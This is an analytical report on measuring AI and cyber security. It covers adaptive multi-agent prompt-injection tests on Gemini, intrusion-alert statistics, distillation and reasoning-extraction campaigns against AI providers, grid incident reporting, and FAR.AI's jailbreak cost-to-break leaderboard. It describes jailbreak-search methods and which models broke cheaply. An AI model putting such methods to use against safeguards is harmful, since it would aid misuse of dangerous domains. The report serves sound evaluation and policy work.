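The provider should rerun a fixed test after any change to the model, its safeguards, its instructions or its tools. A fixed list of attacks also becomes less informative as developers learn from it. Gray Swan has tried to slow this by withholding much of its attack data and planning new competitions every quarter. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks from Gray Swan's competitions succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Developers receive some of the data to improve their defences, so the low rate may partly reflect defences specific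 to those attacks.

Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a stronger automated attacker from sixteen AI agents, which worked in teams, shared notes and tried to make a target agent take an action that its user hadn't requested. When weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted every attack in all 100 scenarios, with up to 150 attempts at each. When Argon was also the attacker, the target resisted every attack in 87 scenarios, and in 66 when the attacker had up to 320 attempts.

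The first result alone would have put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3%. The stronger attacker succeeded in 13% of the same number of attempts. The bound was correct for the weaker attackers, but testing them more times would not have shown how often a stronger attacker would succeed.

These rates don't directly measure harm. The requested actions were mostly harmless, so a model that would refuse to steal files might still have complied. The researchers had also switched off Google's defences outside the model. With those defences on, a weaker attacker succeeded against an older Gemini model in 6 of 80 scenarios, with up to 25 attempts at each.

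An adaptive test is better evidence of how a system would do against a determined attacker, but the result depends on who attacked and how hard they tried, so the provider should report both. The release of a much stronger attacking model is a reason to retest. So is a new attack that beats a more resistant system, since such attacks tend to transfer to weaker ones. An attack that beats only weaker systems is less urgent, but adding it to the fixed list takes little effort.

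The regulator can ask the provider to divide the 500 attacks into those from a list of known attacks and those adapted to its system. If 480 came from a list and all failed, while 10 of the other 20 succeeded, the overall pass rate would be 98%. The 50% success rate of the adapted attacks would matter more to anyone worried about a determined attacker.

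## What a count of intrusion attempts counts

The provider can list all 500 of its simulated attacks, because somebody ran them on purpose. It has no such list of the real attacks on its system. When it reports that it stopped 1.2 million intrusion attempts last quarter, it is counting events that its monitoring tools noticed and its own rules classed as attempts. The tools miss some attempts and mistake some harmless events for attempts, so the count is:

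reported count = real attempts × detection rate + false alarms

The detection rate is the share of real attempts that the provider notices. Because this provider counts only the attempts it stopped, the rate here is the share that it both noticed and stopped. Very different quarters could produce the same 1.2 million:

| Real attempts | Share noticed and stopped | False alarms | Reported count | Attempts not stopped |
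|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250,000 | 92% | 50,000 | 1,200,000 | 100,000 |
| 2,300,000 | 50% | 50,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,150,000 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 1,110,000 | 1,200,000 | 10,000 |

In the last case, more than nine-tenths of the count is harmless activity. The provider can check this fairly easily by having analysts investigate a random sample of the 1.2 million events. The detection rate is harder to estimate, because nobody has a record of the attempts the tools missed. One way to estimate it is to run simulated attacks and count how many the tools detect.

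### Comparing two firms

Suppose firm A faces 10,000 attempts and stops 99% of them, while firm B faces 1,000 and stops 10%. If there are no false alarms, A reports 9,900 stopped attempts and B reports 100. A's count is 99 times as high, yet A misses 100 attempts and B misses 900.

A board member who takes a high count as a sign of danger would prefer B, and one who takes it as a sign of vigilance would prefer A. The second would be right here, but only by luck, because a firm that faced a million attempts and stopped 1% of them would report 10,000, slightly more than A, and miss 990,000. A firm's count can also rise because its security has improved. If B buys better tools and stops 60% of attempts, its count goes from 100 to 600 while the number it misses falls from 900 to 400.

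Counts of repaired software flaws are ambiguous in the same way. The essay *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security* compares them to mice caught in a trap. A caught mouse is evidence that the house has mice and that the trap works. An empty trap could mean that there are no mice or that the bait was wrong.

### Why a count rises

If the provider reports 1.8 million stopped attempts next quarter, more attackers may have targeted it. It may also have installed better sensors or adopted a looser definition of an attempt, or one of its detection rules may have started to produce more false alarms. These causes leave different traces in the provider's records:

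| Cause | Where the extra events appear | Last quarter's data, recounted with this quarter's tools and definition |
|---|---|---|
| More attackers | Across many rules and sources, and often at other companies too | Still about 1.2 million |
| Better sensors | In traffic that the old sensors covered badly, from the day of installation | Higher, if the provider kept the raw traffic |
| A looser definition | In one kind of event, from the day of the change | Higher, although the raw events are the same |
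| A noisier rule | Under one rule, often from a few sources, and analysts dismiss most of them | Higher if someone changed the rule, about 1.2 million if harmless traffic changed |

The recount is the most useful check, but the provider can do it only while it keeps the records. A rule can also start producing more false alarms without anyone changing it, for example when staff start using new software whose traffic resembles an attack. The recount then gives 1.2 million, just as it would with more attackers, so someone has to investigate a sample of the new events to find the cause. Causes can also overlap, since a company that has just been attacked is likely to buy new sensors.

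### Rare attacks among many events

Like a judge's false alarms, a monitoring tool's do the most damage when the attacks of interest are rare. Suppose a company's tools examine a million events, of which 10 are real attacks. The tools flag 90% of the real attacks and 0.1% of the harmless events:

alerts = 0.9 × 10 + 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 9 + 1,000 = 1,009

Fewer than 1% of the alerts are real, although the tools classify 99.9% of events correctly. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.0009%.

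The total number of alerts is also a poor measure of trends in attacks. If real attacks doubled to 20, the expected total would rise from 1,009 to 1,018. The number of false alarms would typically vary by about 30 in either direction by chance, so nobody watching the total would notice the increase. If a change to one rule raised the false-alarm rate to 0.15%, there would be 500 more alerts even though the number of attacks hadn't changed.

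Crude attempts are common, since automated scans reach almost every server on the internet. Most of the 1.2 million attempts the provider counted could easily be real but trivial. The base-rate problem applies to the few serious attacks among them.

### Four years of alerts at a research centre

Organisations rarely publish their alert records, but the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois gave researchers access to its own. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses 115.6 million alerts from NCSA's network monitoring tool, recorded from April 2018 to July 2022 with a gap of a few months in 2020. NCSA has thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users, and nine people work in its security operations centre, which watches for attacks and responds to them.

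The researchers sorted the alerts by cause. A true attack was one that compromised a system or caused damage. They identified these attacks from the security team's forensic reports, then looked for alerts with matching dates and network addresses. An attack attempt was a malicious attack that failed. To find attempts, they used an automatic blocker that NCSA introduced in 2020, which acts only on patterns that strongly suggest an attack. A benign trigger was an alert that correctly matched a rule but had an acceptable explanation, such as an old system that the team already knew used weak encryption. The researchers reviewed every category of alert with two NCSA analysts to find benign triggers, and removed them from the blocked alerts. They classed alerts that fit none of these categories as unknown.

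This is how they divided the alerts from the 578 days after the blocker came into use:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 7.06 million | 49% |
| Attack attempts | 3.95 million | 27% |
| Unknown | 3.42 million | 24% |
| True attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |

The unknown alerts could include more attempts, more benign triggers, or true attacks that the team never discovered.

The blocked alerts are the closest equivalent to the provider's 1.2 million. If NCSA had announced all 6.5 million alerts its blocker handled as blocked intrusion attempts, about 39% of them would have been benign triggers. Of the alerts that did reflect attempts, about 97% were for scans, in which someone checks a network for addresses or services that respond.

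Firms that NCSA had hired for penetration tests and compliance audits set off 2.7 million alerts, almost a fifth of the total. Most concerned a serious flaw in the Log4j software, disclosed in late 2021, so NCSA's own contractors caused much of what looked like a surge of attacks in early 2022. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up and not documented.

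Grouping changed the total even more. The monitoring tool combined many scans from the same address into one alert. When the researchers separated the scans by target, 14.4 million alerts became 49.5 million. If the provider's tools group scans similarly, separating them by target could raise its count from 1.2 million to about 4.1 million without any change in what the attackers did.

The average number of alerts fell from 134,738 a day before the gap in the data to 24,965 a day after it. A botnet (a network of hijacked computers) had scanned NCSA heavily in 2018, and by the later period the team had tuned its rules and begun to block addresses automatically. All of these probably contributed to the fall, but the totals don't show how much each one did.

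Eleven true attacks occurred over the four years, and seven of them triggered relevant alerts. For two of the seven, the alert logs are missing and the evidence comes from incident reports. Account holders reported two of the other four attacks, and the team learned of the remaining two from other people or tools. Seven of 11 is a detection rate of 64%, but with so few attacks the 95% confidence interval runs from 31% to 89%. The true rate could also be lower, because the 11 include only attacks that somebody discovered.

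The number of alerts was a poor guide to the number of attacks. A single attack in November 2021 accounts for 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts in the table. The intruder got into a database server through a username that had no password, and nothing triggered an alert before or during the break-in. The alerts began two minutes later, when the intruder started using the server to scan other computers, and an analyst recognised the attack after about three and a half hours. An intruder who had not scanned other computers might have gone unnoticed. Another attack from the same period triggered only one alert, on a day with 24,921 alerts in total.

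NCSA is unusual in running an open network that outside researchers can connect to, so Yang and colleagues don't expect their percentages to hold everywhere. They also had no access to alerts from tools that monitor individual computers, and those tools may detect attacks that network monitoring misses.

### What AI companies count

AI providers also count prompts that their filters flag, accounts that they ban, and campaigns to copy a model through its public interface. Developers usually call this copying distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own models but object when others do it without permission. Each request may look harmless, so a provider has to recognise the copying from a pattern across many requests and accounts.

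Developers disclosed several campaigns in 2026 and measured them in different units. Google counted requests, and The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports more than 100,000 in one campaign against Gemini. Anthropic counted exchanges and accounts. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a similar accusation from June, of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts.

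Anthropic's June disclosure reports about 80% more exchanges than its February disclosure, but only about 4% more accounts. These differences aren't growth rates, because the February disclosure combines three campaigns without giving dates, while the June one covers a single campaign over about six weeks. The number of exchanges is also a crude measure of what the attackers gained. DeepSeek had the fewest, just over 150,000, but some of its prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step. Such responses may be worth more per exchange for training a model.

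Accounts are an awkward unit to count because attackers can replace them. Anthropic describes resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account it bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. If a provider banned 1,000 of a reseller's accounts every week and the reseller replaced them all, the provider could report 13,000 bans a quarter while the copying continued. The resellers also mix copying with unrelated requests from other customers, so counting every exchange from a fraudulent account would overstate the copying.

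OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, is about attempts to extract "protected reasoning", the model's internal record of working through a task, which OpenAI shows users only in summary. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users fit the pattern it was looking for. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

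On the two busiest days, users sent an average of only four prompts each, so a simple limit on requests per account would probably have stopped few of them. OpenAI could count only prompts that fit a pattern it had recognised, so the total would leave out anyone who extracted reasoning in a different way.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) points out that the 16,000 were attempts. Almost any number of them could have succeeded. In OpenAI's later internal tests, attacks that tried to extract reasoning from earlier questions succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. At the first rate, 16,000 attempts would produce about 8,600 successes, and at the second about 32. Neither figure is an estimate for July, because OpenAI tested newer models and used its own attackers.

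In November OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a broader account of its defences. According to 日本時事新聞, the company acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the number rose sharply over the summer. More people may have been copying its models, or OpenAI may have become better at finding them, since it expanded its network monitoring in response to the July campaign. OpenAI's new usage policies, which took effect on 20 November, explicitly forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning and require companies that resell direct access to get approval. If bans rise again this winter, the new rules may be part of the reason.

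Some bans are mistakes. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, collects complaints from users who said they had lost accounts they used only for themselves. OpenAI had not commented and the complaints are unverified, but the article also describes an earlier case in which OpenAI apologised to a security researcher and restored an account 11 days after banning it.

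日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's November publication gives no rate of wrongful blocks, while Anthropic puts the rate for its own measures against reasoning extraction below 0.1% of legitimate requests. That is a good result, but at 0.1%, a provider with a billion legitimate requests a quarter would wrongly block a million of them, which would be most of the invented provider's 1.2 million.

A provider's count also omits what attackers do outside its services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that abusers were increasingly using several AI models. After OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind a covert influence operation, part of the network kept operating on X.

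eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* describes a September advisory from three US agencies. They accused Chinese companies, which they said had been running such campaigns since at least late 2024, of sending millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. China disputes the accusations. The agencies said that some of the requests went through cloud companies and resellers, and a developer that sees only the reseller's account could mistake many attackers for one customer.

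For influence operations, OpenAI has used a larger unit, the cluster of accounts, and a separate measure of harm. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of banned accounts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans China-linked ChatGPT accounts* reports that OpenAI rated activity from this investigation "Category One" on a scale of impact, meaning that it stayed on one platform, with no evidence that it reached a genuine audience. A regulator can learn more from this than from an announcement of thousands of bans, though the announcement would be more impressive.

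### The case for counting, and the case against

A provider that keeps its sensors and definitions stable can use counts to follow what attackers are doing. For example, when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it saw nearly half of the campaign's traffic move to that model within 24 hours. A provider that has to upgrade a sensor can keep the old one running for a while and compare the two sets of counts.

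Managers also need counts to plan staffing. Even with NCSA's blocker in place, about 13,800 alerts a day remained, or roughly 1,500 for each of the nine team members. Breaking the alerts down by type helps the team decide which rules to repair and what else to block automatically.

Records of attempts can reveal new methods and give early warning. The intruder who broke into NCSA's database server in November 2021 had scanned the network on five days about a month earlier, triggering five alerts. Nobody would have noticed five extra alerts in the daily totals, but a record sorted by attacker might have shown that someone kept coming back.

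Other companies can benefit from the same information. OpenAI said that other companies' models had the weakness behind the July campaign, and it shared what it knew with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. This benefit is one reason a regulator might require companies to report attempts as well as incidents, though those who receive a warning need to know the attack method much more than the number of attempts.

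The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks that counts of blocked attacks don't really show how secure a company is. In a 2015 interview, published as Tenable's *Bruce Schneier on Security Metrics that Matter*, Schneier suggested measuring the security team instead, including whether and when it responds to an attack and how fast it closes serious incidents. Schneier also worried that companies had enough data to support any story they liked.

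Counts can also create bad incentives. *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security* warns that engineers will stop admitting mistakes if managers punish them for it. A provider that expects criticism for a high attempt count could make its sensors less sensitive, and one that expects praise for blocking attacks could count every scan separately. The essay recommends tracking the share of reported flaws that repeat an earlier type. A provider could similarly report how many successful attacks used a method it had already seen.

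Schneier's objection seems right about any single total. The provider's 1.2 million is weak evidence of security because it leaves out the attempts that succeeded. The objection is weaker against a detailed record that the provider's own staff use. NCSA's network alerts helped its team find seven of the 11 known attacks, but a board that received only the total of 115.6 million could not have learned from it that any attacks had occurred.

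## When a regulator required reports of attempted intrusions

Since 2021, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the power grid, has required grid operators to report attempts to break into their protected systems. It let the operators decide what counts as an attempt. They filed two reports in the first year and one in the fifth.

### Why FERC wanted reports of attempts

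The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops the grid's mandatory technical standards, and FERC approves them and can order changes. Under the standard in force until the end of 2020, an operator had to report a cyber incident only if it had "compromised or disrupted one or more reliability tasks", the jobs that keep the grid running. Operators reported no such incidents in 2015 or 2016.

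NERC warned in 2017 that a year without reportable incidents did not necessarily mean the risk was low. It recommended that reports include harmless incidents that might be precursors to something more serious. FERC agreed and issued Order No. 848 in July 2018. Its main reason, given in the Federal Register's *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards* (2018), was that the old reporting threshold might understate the true scope of the threat.

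The order directed NERC to require reports of both successful and attempted compromises of the "electronic security perimeter", the border around a network that connects important grid control systems. The requirement also covered the equipment that guards and monitors this border, such as firewalls and login servers, because an attacker who took over that equipment could get inside more easily. Each report had to describe the method of attack, how far the intruder got or tried to get, and, where possible, the effect on operations. NERC also had to publish an anonymised summary every year.

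FERC thought the extra work was reasonable because operators already had to log failed logins and other blocked access. The main new task was to decide which logged events were attempts to compromise a system.

### Each operator's own definition

NERC's new standard, CIP-008-6, took effect on 1 January 2021. It requires each operator to write its own criteria for an attempt and apply them. An operator must report an actual compromise within an hour of identifying it, and an attempt by the end of the next calendar day. The time limit for reporting an attempt starts only when the operator decides that an event meets its criteria.

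NERC argued that operators' systems differ too much for a single definition, and that each operator could catch real attempts better if it decided what was suspicious on its own network. Operators later defended this flexibility by pointing out that a scan from outside may be worth reporting if it hits a firewall that sits directly between the internet and the control network, but has little bearing on the grid if it hits the outermost of several firewalls.

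FERC accepted the argument in June 2019. In its approval, FERC's *Petition of North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2019), it estimated the paperwork at 12 incident reports a year from each of 288 operators, or 3,456 in all. This looks like a round figure of one a month and was not a forecast of attacks, but the actual numbers were far lower:

| Year | Reports under CIP-008-6 |
|---|---|
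| 2021 | 2 |
| 2022 | 8 |
| 2023 | 3 |
| 2024 | 3 |
| 2025 | 1 |

The figures through 2024 come from NERC's *Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025), which classes all 16 reports as attempts rather than actual compromises. RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026) gives the 2025 figure and describes it as a continued decline. These numbers are too small to establish a trend. Even if the underlying rate had not changed between 2024 and 2025, the four reports from those years would split at least as unevenly as three to one about 63% of the time.

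The number of attempts in the three reports from 2024 also depends on what counts as one attempt. In the first, an operator received 20 alerts about failed logins from addresses in Wyoming and Florida. Both addresses used the same username, so the operator inferred a single attacker and reported one attempt. The second report covered two attempts about a month apart, in which attackers made many failed logins and locked staff out of their accounts. In total, the three reports contained four attempts, but they would have contained at least 20 more if every failed login had counted.

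In the third report, a foreign address tried to scan a control network before a firewall blocked it. NCSA, the research centre that Yang and colleagues studied, recorded about 3.8 million alerts for automatically blocked scans in 578 days. A grid control network should be much harder to reach from outside, but part of the difference also comes from what is counted, since people decide whether to file a grid report.

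### What the 2022 study found

In the third quarter of 2021, NERC and its regional partners began to investigate the low numbers. NERC's *CIP-008-6 Effectiveness Study Summary* (2022) states that the number of reported incidents or attempts had not materially changed since the new standard took effect. The investigators reviewed data from earlier compliance checks and sent a questionnaire to about 30 operators, who took part voluntarily. It covered their reporting criteria, internal controls, training and tools, and reporting practices. The regional partners also answered questions about what their auditors had seen.

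Most of the operators had advanced detection tools, adequately trained staff, and procedures for detecting and reporting incidents. The investigators found the weakness in the standard, which allowed subjective criteria for what counted as an attempt. Most operators also left part of that decision to their staff's discretion.

The study recommended a minimum threshold that every operator would have to apply, so that serious attempts would not be buried under reports of every scan of an internet-facing firewall, every phishing email and every file flagged by antivirus software. The summary does not propose a specific threshold or estimate how many attempts had gone unreported. Operators who volunteered may also have had better procedures than those who did not.

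### Nine definitions of an attempt

In July 2023, NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2023) published the criteria of nine unnamed operators. One counted any unapproved scan of its protected systems. Another counted "persistent intrusion attempts" by a malicious actor at the network's access point, but listed failed access from an unexpected address among low-risk events that needed no report. A third required its cybersecurity director, or a delegate, to judge that the intent was malicious. A fourth relied on "accumulated knowledge and professional expertise" to decide.

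NERC also found that some operators had defined attempts so narrowly that they would never have to report one separately from an actual compromise. According to NERC's *Meeting Notes* (2023), Barry Kuehnle, a FERC staff member who had taken part in audits, said that some definitions were written to exclude every attempt and that operators classified similar events differently.

To see how much this matters, suppose that outsiders scan an operator's protected network 5,000 times in a year and its firewall blocks every scan. Analysts consider four of the attackers persistent and malicious, but the cybersecurity director is convinced of malicious intent in only one case, which involved a single scan. The operator could truthfully give any of these totals:

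| What counts as an attempt | Attempts in the year |
|---|---|
| Any unapproved scan of protected systems | 5,000 |
| A persistent campaign by a malicious actor | 4 |
| An event that the director judges malicious | 1 |
| Only events that the operator must report as compromises anyway | 0 |

The previous section's equation for a reported count can't reconcile these totals, because the definition determines what a "real attempt" is before anyone measures the detection rate. Better sensors wouldn't help either, since this operator already detected every scan.

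Some cases that auditors found are harder to defend as differences of definition. One operator discovered malware on a grid control system but decided the system was not compromised, because it was isolated and the malware could not contact the server that controlled the malware. Another found malicious code in a system's recycle bin and reached the same conclusion because a person would have had to activate the code. NERC called such interpretations unreasonable. In approving the new standard, FERC had cited NERC's explanation that operators would have to report malware on these systems even if the systems still worked.

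NERC did not date the audits, so these cases may fall outside the years in the table. They are still a strong reason not to treat the absence of reported compromises as evidence that none occurred.

### The dispute over a common threshold

In late 2022, NERC asked for comments on a minimum threshold and received 37 sets of responses from about 72 companies. Many opposed the change. In NERC's *Comment Report* (2022), Sunflower Electric Power Corporation objected that NERC was treating the number of reports as a sign of better security. Sunflower asked how many reports NERC wanted, if it expected more: "One? Two? 100?" Sunflower also thought NERC had begun its study too soon after the standard took effect to draw broad conclusions.

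The Edison Electric Institute, a trade association, argued that operators have several layers of defence and stop most attacks at the edge of the corporate network, long before they reach the control systems. Others pointed out that companies with gas pipelines or nuclear plants already report incidents to other agencies under different rules. Another set of definitions could confuse the analysts who have to apply them during an attack.

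The argument about layers of defence is good. It could explain why a well-defended operator has nothing to report for years, and it undermines judging the standard by the number of reports. But it doesn't explain why two operators would classify the same event differently. Kuehnle answered Sunflower's question about numbers fairly directly, saying that more reports were not the goal. A common threshold could even lead to fewer reports from operators with broad definitions, and it would make the totals easier to compare.

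Not all responses opposed a threshold. A committee of regional grid operators suggested basing it on existing rules about detecting malicious traffic and raising alerts, but doubted this would greatly change what operators reported.

Critics outside the industry think that serious incidents are missing from the record. Control Global's *NERC cybersecurity incident reporting is obscuring the truth* (2023) compares the eight reports for 2022 with those that utilities filed with the Department of Energy. The utilities' filings listed 10 cyberattacks that year and 35 cases in which a staffed control centre completely lost the ability to monitor or control its part of the grid for at least 30 minutes.

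The critics' comparison does not show that operators broke the rules by leaving out the other 37 events. The article counts all 35 losses of monitoring or control as cyber incidents, but equipment failure or human error can cause them without an attacker. NERC's figures also leave out local distribution networks and facilities classed as low-impact. In one such case, the article reports, unauthorised users had access to equipment at a substation for seven months before anyone discovered it, but NERC's rules did not require the operator to report it. The critics have therefore shown that the official count covers only part of the problem.

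Miller writes in *Four Years In* that some operators disclose only what the rules explicitly require, because they fear compliance investigations or leaks. NERC both runs the centre that receives the reports and enforces the standards, so an operator may worry that reporting an attempt will draw attention to its own mistakes.

### Where the revision stands

RTO Insider's *CIP-008-6* reports that NERC's Standards Committee at first declined to advance the project and asked for a fuller response to the criticism. According to NERC's *Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold*, the committee accepted the request for a revision on 19 July 2023. The drafting team then had to agree on how to define an attempt and establish intent.

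In May 2025 one member proposed a definition that did not depend on intent. According to NERC's *Meeting Notes* (2025), it would cover any action that "circumvents, disables, or renders ineffective" a required security control, whatever the practical effect on the grid. An intruder who got past one control and was stopped by the next would count, but a scan that the first firewall blocked probably would not, so one of the three reports from 2024 might have been unnecessary. By July the team had instead focused its draft definitions on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems and data, and it voted to release them for informal comment.

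The comment period on the draft, CIP-008-8, ended in October 2025, when the project was not a high priority for NERC. In August 2026, NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) estimated that drafting would finish by December. The industry must then vote on the text, and more than 80% of first ballots on NERC's recent projects have failed. If the text passes, NERC's board and FERC must still approve it.

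In March 2026, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved changes to 11 security standards, including the one on incident reporting. Those changes adapt the rules to virtual machines and take effect on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026). The common threshold for attempts is a separate project, and more than eight years after Order No. 848, operators still write their own definitions.

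### What carries over to AI providers

The grid's experience is good evidence that a duty to report attempts does not by itself produce comparable figures. An industry can truthfully report thousands of attempts or almost none, depending on how "attempt" is defined. The provider with 1.2 million stopped attempts also wrote its own definition, so a regulator should read that definition before comparing the count with anyone else's. The regulator can also describe the same few events to several providers and ask each one which events it would report. This would expose most of the differences without requiring access to anyone's logs.

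The low number of attempts reported on the grid is a poor guide to how many an AI provider should expect. Grid operators try to keep outsiders away from their control networks, so an attempt that reaches one is unusual and may deserve its own report. An AI provider invites the public to send prompts to its model, so a definition based on crossing a perimeter would miss every jailbreak attempt.

The servers that hold a model's weights are a closer match to the control networks that NERC covers, because few people have a legitimate reason to connect to them. A regulator could reasonably ask for a short account of each serious attempt to reach these servers, as NERC does for control networks. There may be thousands of jailbreak attempts a day, so for those the regulator would need totals and a sample.

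A legal duty to report attempted intrusions could also change what an AI provider counts as one. If every reported attempt might lead to an investigation, the provider that now advertises 1.2 million attempts could adopt a narrower definition and report three.

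## Cost to break, detection rate and recovery time

A regulator can supplement a pass rate and a count of attempts by asking what it costs to break the system, what share of planted attacks the defenders notice, and how long the provider takes to detect, contain and repair a breach. These measures take more work to produce than a pass rate, and they can also mislead.

### The origin of cost to break

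Cryptographers rate a code by what an adversary would have to spend to break it with the best known methods and the cheapest suitable equipment. Schechter's *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002) proposed rating whole computer systems the same way. It defined the cost to break as "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability" in the system. A buyer can compare this cost with what an attacker stands to gain. A thief who wants money will probably leave a system alone if breaking in costs $1,000 and yields only $100.

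Schechter suggested using rewards to estimate the cost of breaking a product. If a company pays $5,000 for a working attack on a competitor's product, the cost to break that product is at most $5,000, because a criminal could have made the same offer. The company can also offer a reward for each new flaw in its own product and repair every flaw reported until the reports stop. It can then claim that a break costs at least as much as the reward, since anyone who could find a flaw for less would have collected it.

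The upper limit is stronger evidence than the lower limit because someone has broken the product. The lower limit depends on whether capable people heard about the reward, had time to try for it, and had no better offer from a criminal or an intelligence agency.

A footnote in the paper adds that the $1,000 system is safe only if the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. This condition matters a great deal for AI because someone who finds a good jailbreak can reuse it, or post it online for anyone to use for free, until the developer fixes the weakness.

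Safes are rated by how long they resist a burglar. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), a survey of ways to measure security, describes research by Leversage and Byres that applies this idea to computers. They estimate the average time to compromise a system separately for attackers at three levels of skill. An estimate of the cost in dollars also needs to specify the attacker's skill, since a beginner may be unable to carry out a break that costs an expert $500, however much they spend.

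### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California, published what an attacker would have to spend on a universal jailbreak for each of four leading AI models. FAR.AI defined a universal jailbreak as a reusable one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that its researchers ran several hundred thousand prompts to work out these costs.

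Timm, Struppek and colleagues set out the method in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and built a toolkit that combines them. They then tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer. They used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

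Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers screened them in two rounds. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least half. They then tried these on 24 more requests, applied the same threshold, and ran the remaining combinations on all 72. The first round alone took 240,000 attempts across the four models.

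| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The lowest cost to break a model in a single domain was $24, for cyber requests to Grok 4.5. A model's security can also differ greatly between domains. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological requests on any of the four models, including the two that did badly in other domains.

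These prices are much more informative than four pass rates would be, because they cover the same attacks under the same conditions and come from an outside organisation. FAR.AI also argues that the weakest model matters most, because an attacker refused by one model can try another. A regulator who oversees several providers would see which model is weakest from a table of prices, but would miss it in four separate reports.

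### What the prices leave out

The price depends heavily on the attacker the researchers imagine. The $24 average is the amount they spent testing Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found there. But a real attacker may need only one jailbreak, and many of the ones they counted are close variants of each other.

Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first that proves reliable. Roughly:

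cost = price per attempt × combinations tried before a success × attempts per combination

This attacker tests each combination on eight requests and runs the promising ones on about 100, enough to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75%. The estimate treats near-duplicates as partly the same discovery, so they reduce the cost less than distinct jailbreaks would. The price for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain then rises to $206, or to $954 if the attacker skips the quick first test and runs every combination in full. The highest of the experiment's three price estimates is about 40 times the lowest, but Timm and colleagues found that the order of the models stayed the same at every setting they tried.

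These prices cover only the fees for using the models, not the work of building the toolkit, so FAR.AI warns that they measure how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices. An attacker without the toolkit might spend more on labour than on fees.

Expertise reduces the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert hadn't tailored the combinations to any particular model, which suggests that someone who did could find even more.

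The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, because nobody broke those two models in the test. It comes from the same reasoning as the upper bound on a clean pass rate. After 1,000 combinations without a success, up to about 0.3% of such combinations could still be universal jailbreaks, so an attacker would have to try at least about 333 on average, which would cost $14,000. If the researchers had tested 10,000 combinations without a success, the bound would have been about ten times as high for the same model. A provider can therefore raise such a bound by paying for more testing with weak attacks.

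The toolkit also excludes attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which were so effective against the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. FAR.AI's co-founder Adam Gleave explains in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that this was deliberate because the test was meant as a minimum that any released model should pass. The $14,000 bound therefore can't be used to estimate what an adaptive attacker would pay.

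The judge's errors probably make the number of universal jailbreaks too low. Team members labelled 600 responses, and the automated judge missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those rates applied to a jailbreak that really worked on 90% of requests, the judge would record about 69%, below the 75% threshold. The researchers couldn't estimate how often the judge missed successes on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because the 200 responses they checked from earlier versions contained no real successes. They also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, only whether they were detailed and relevant.

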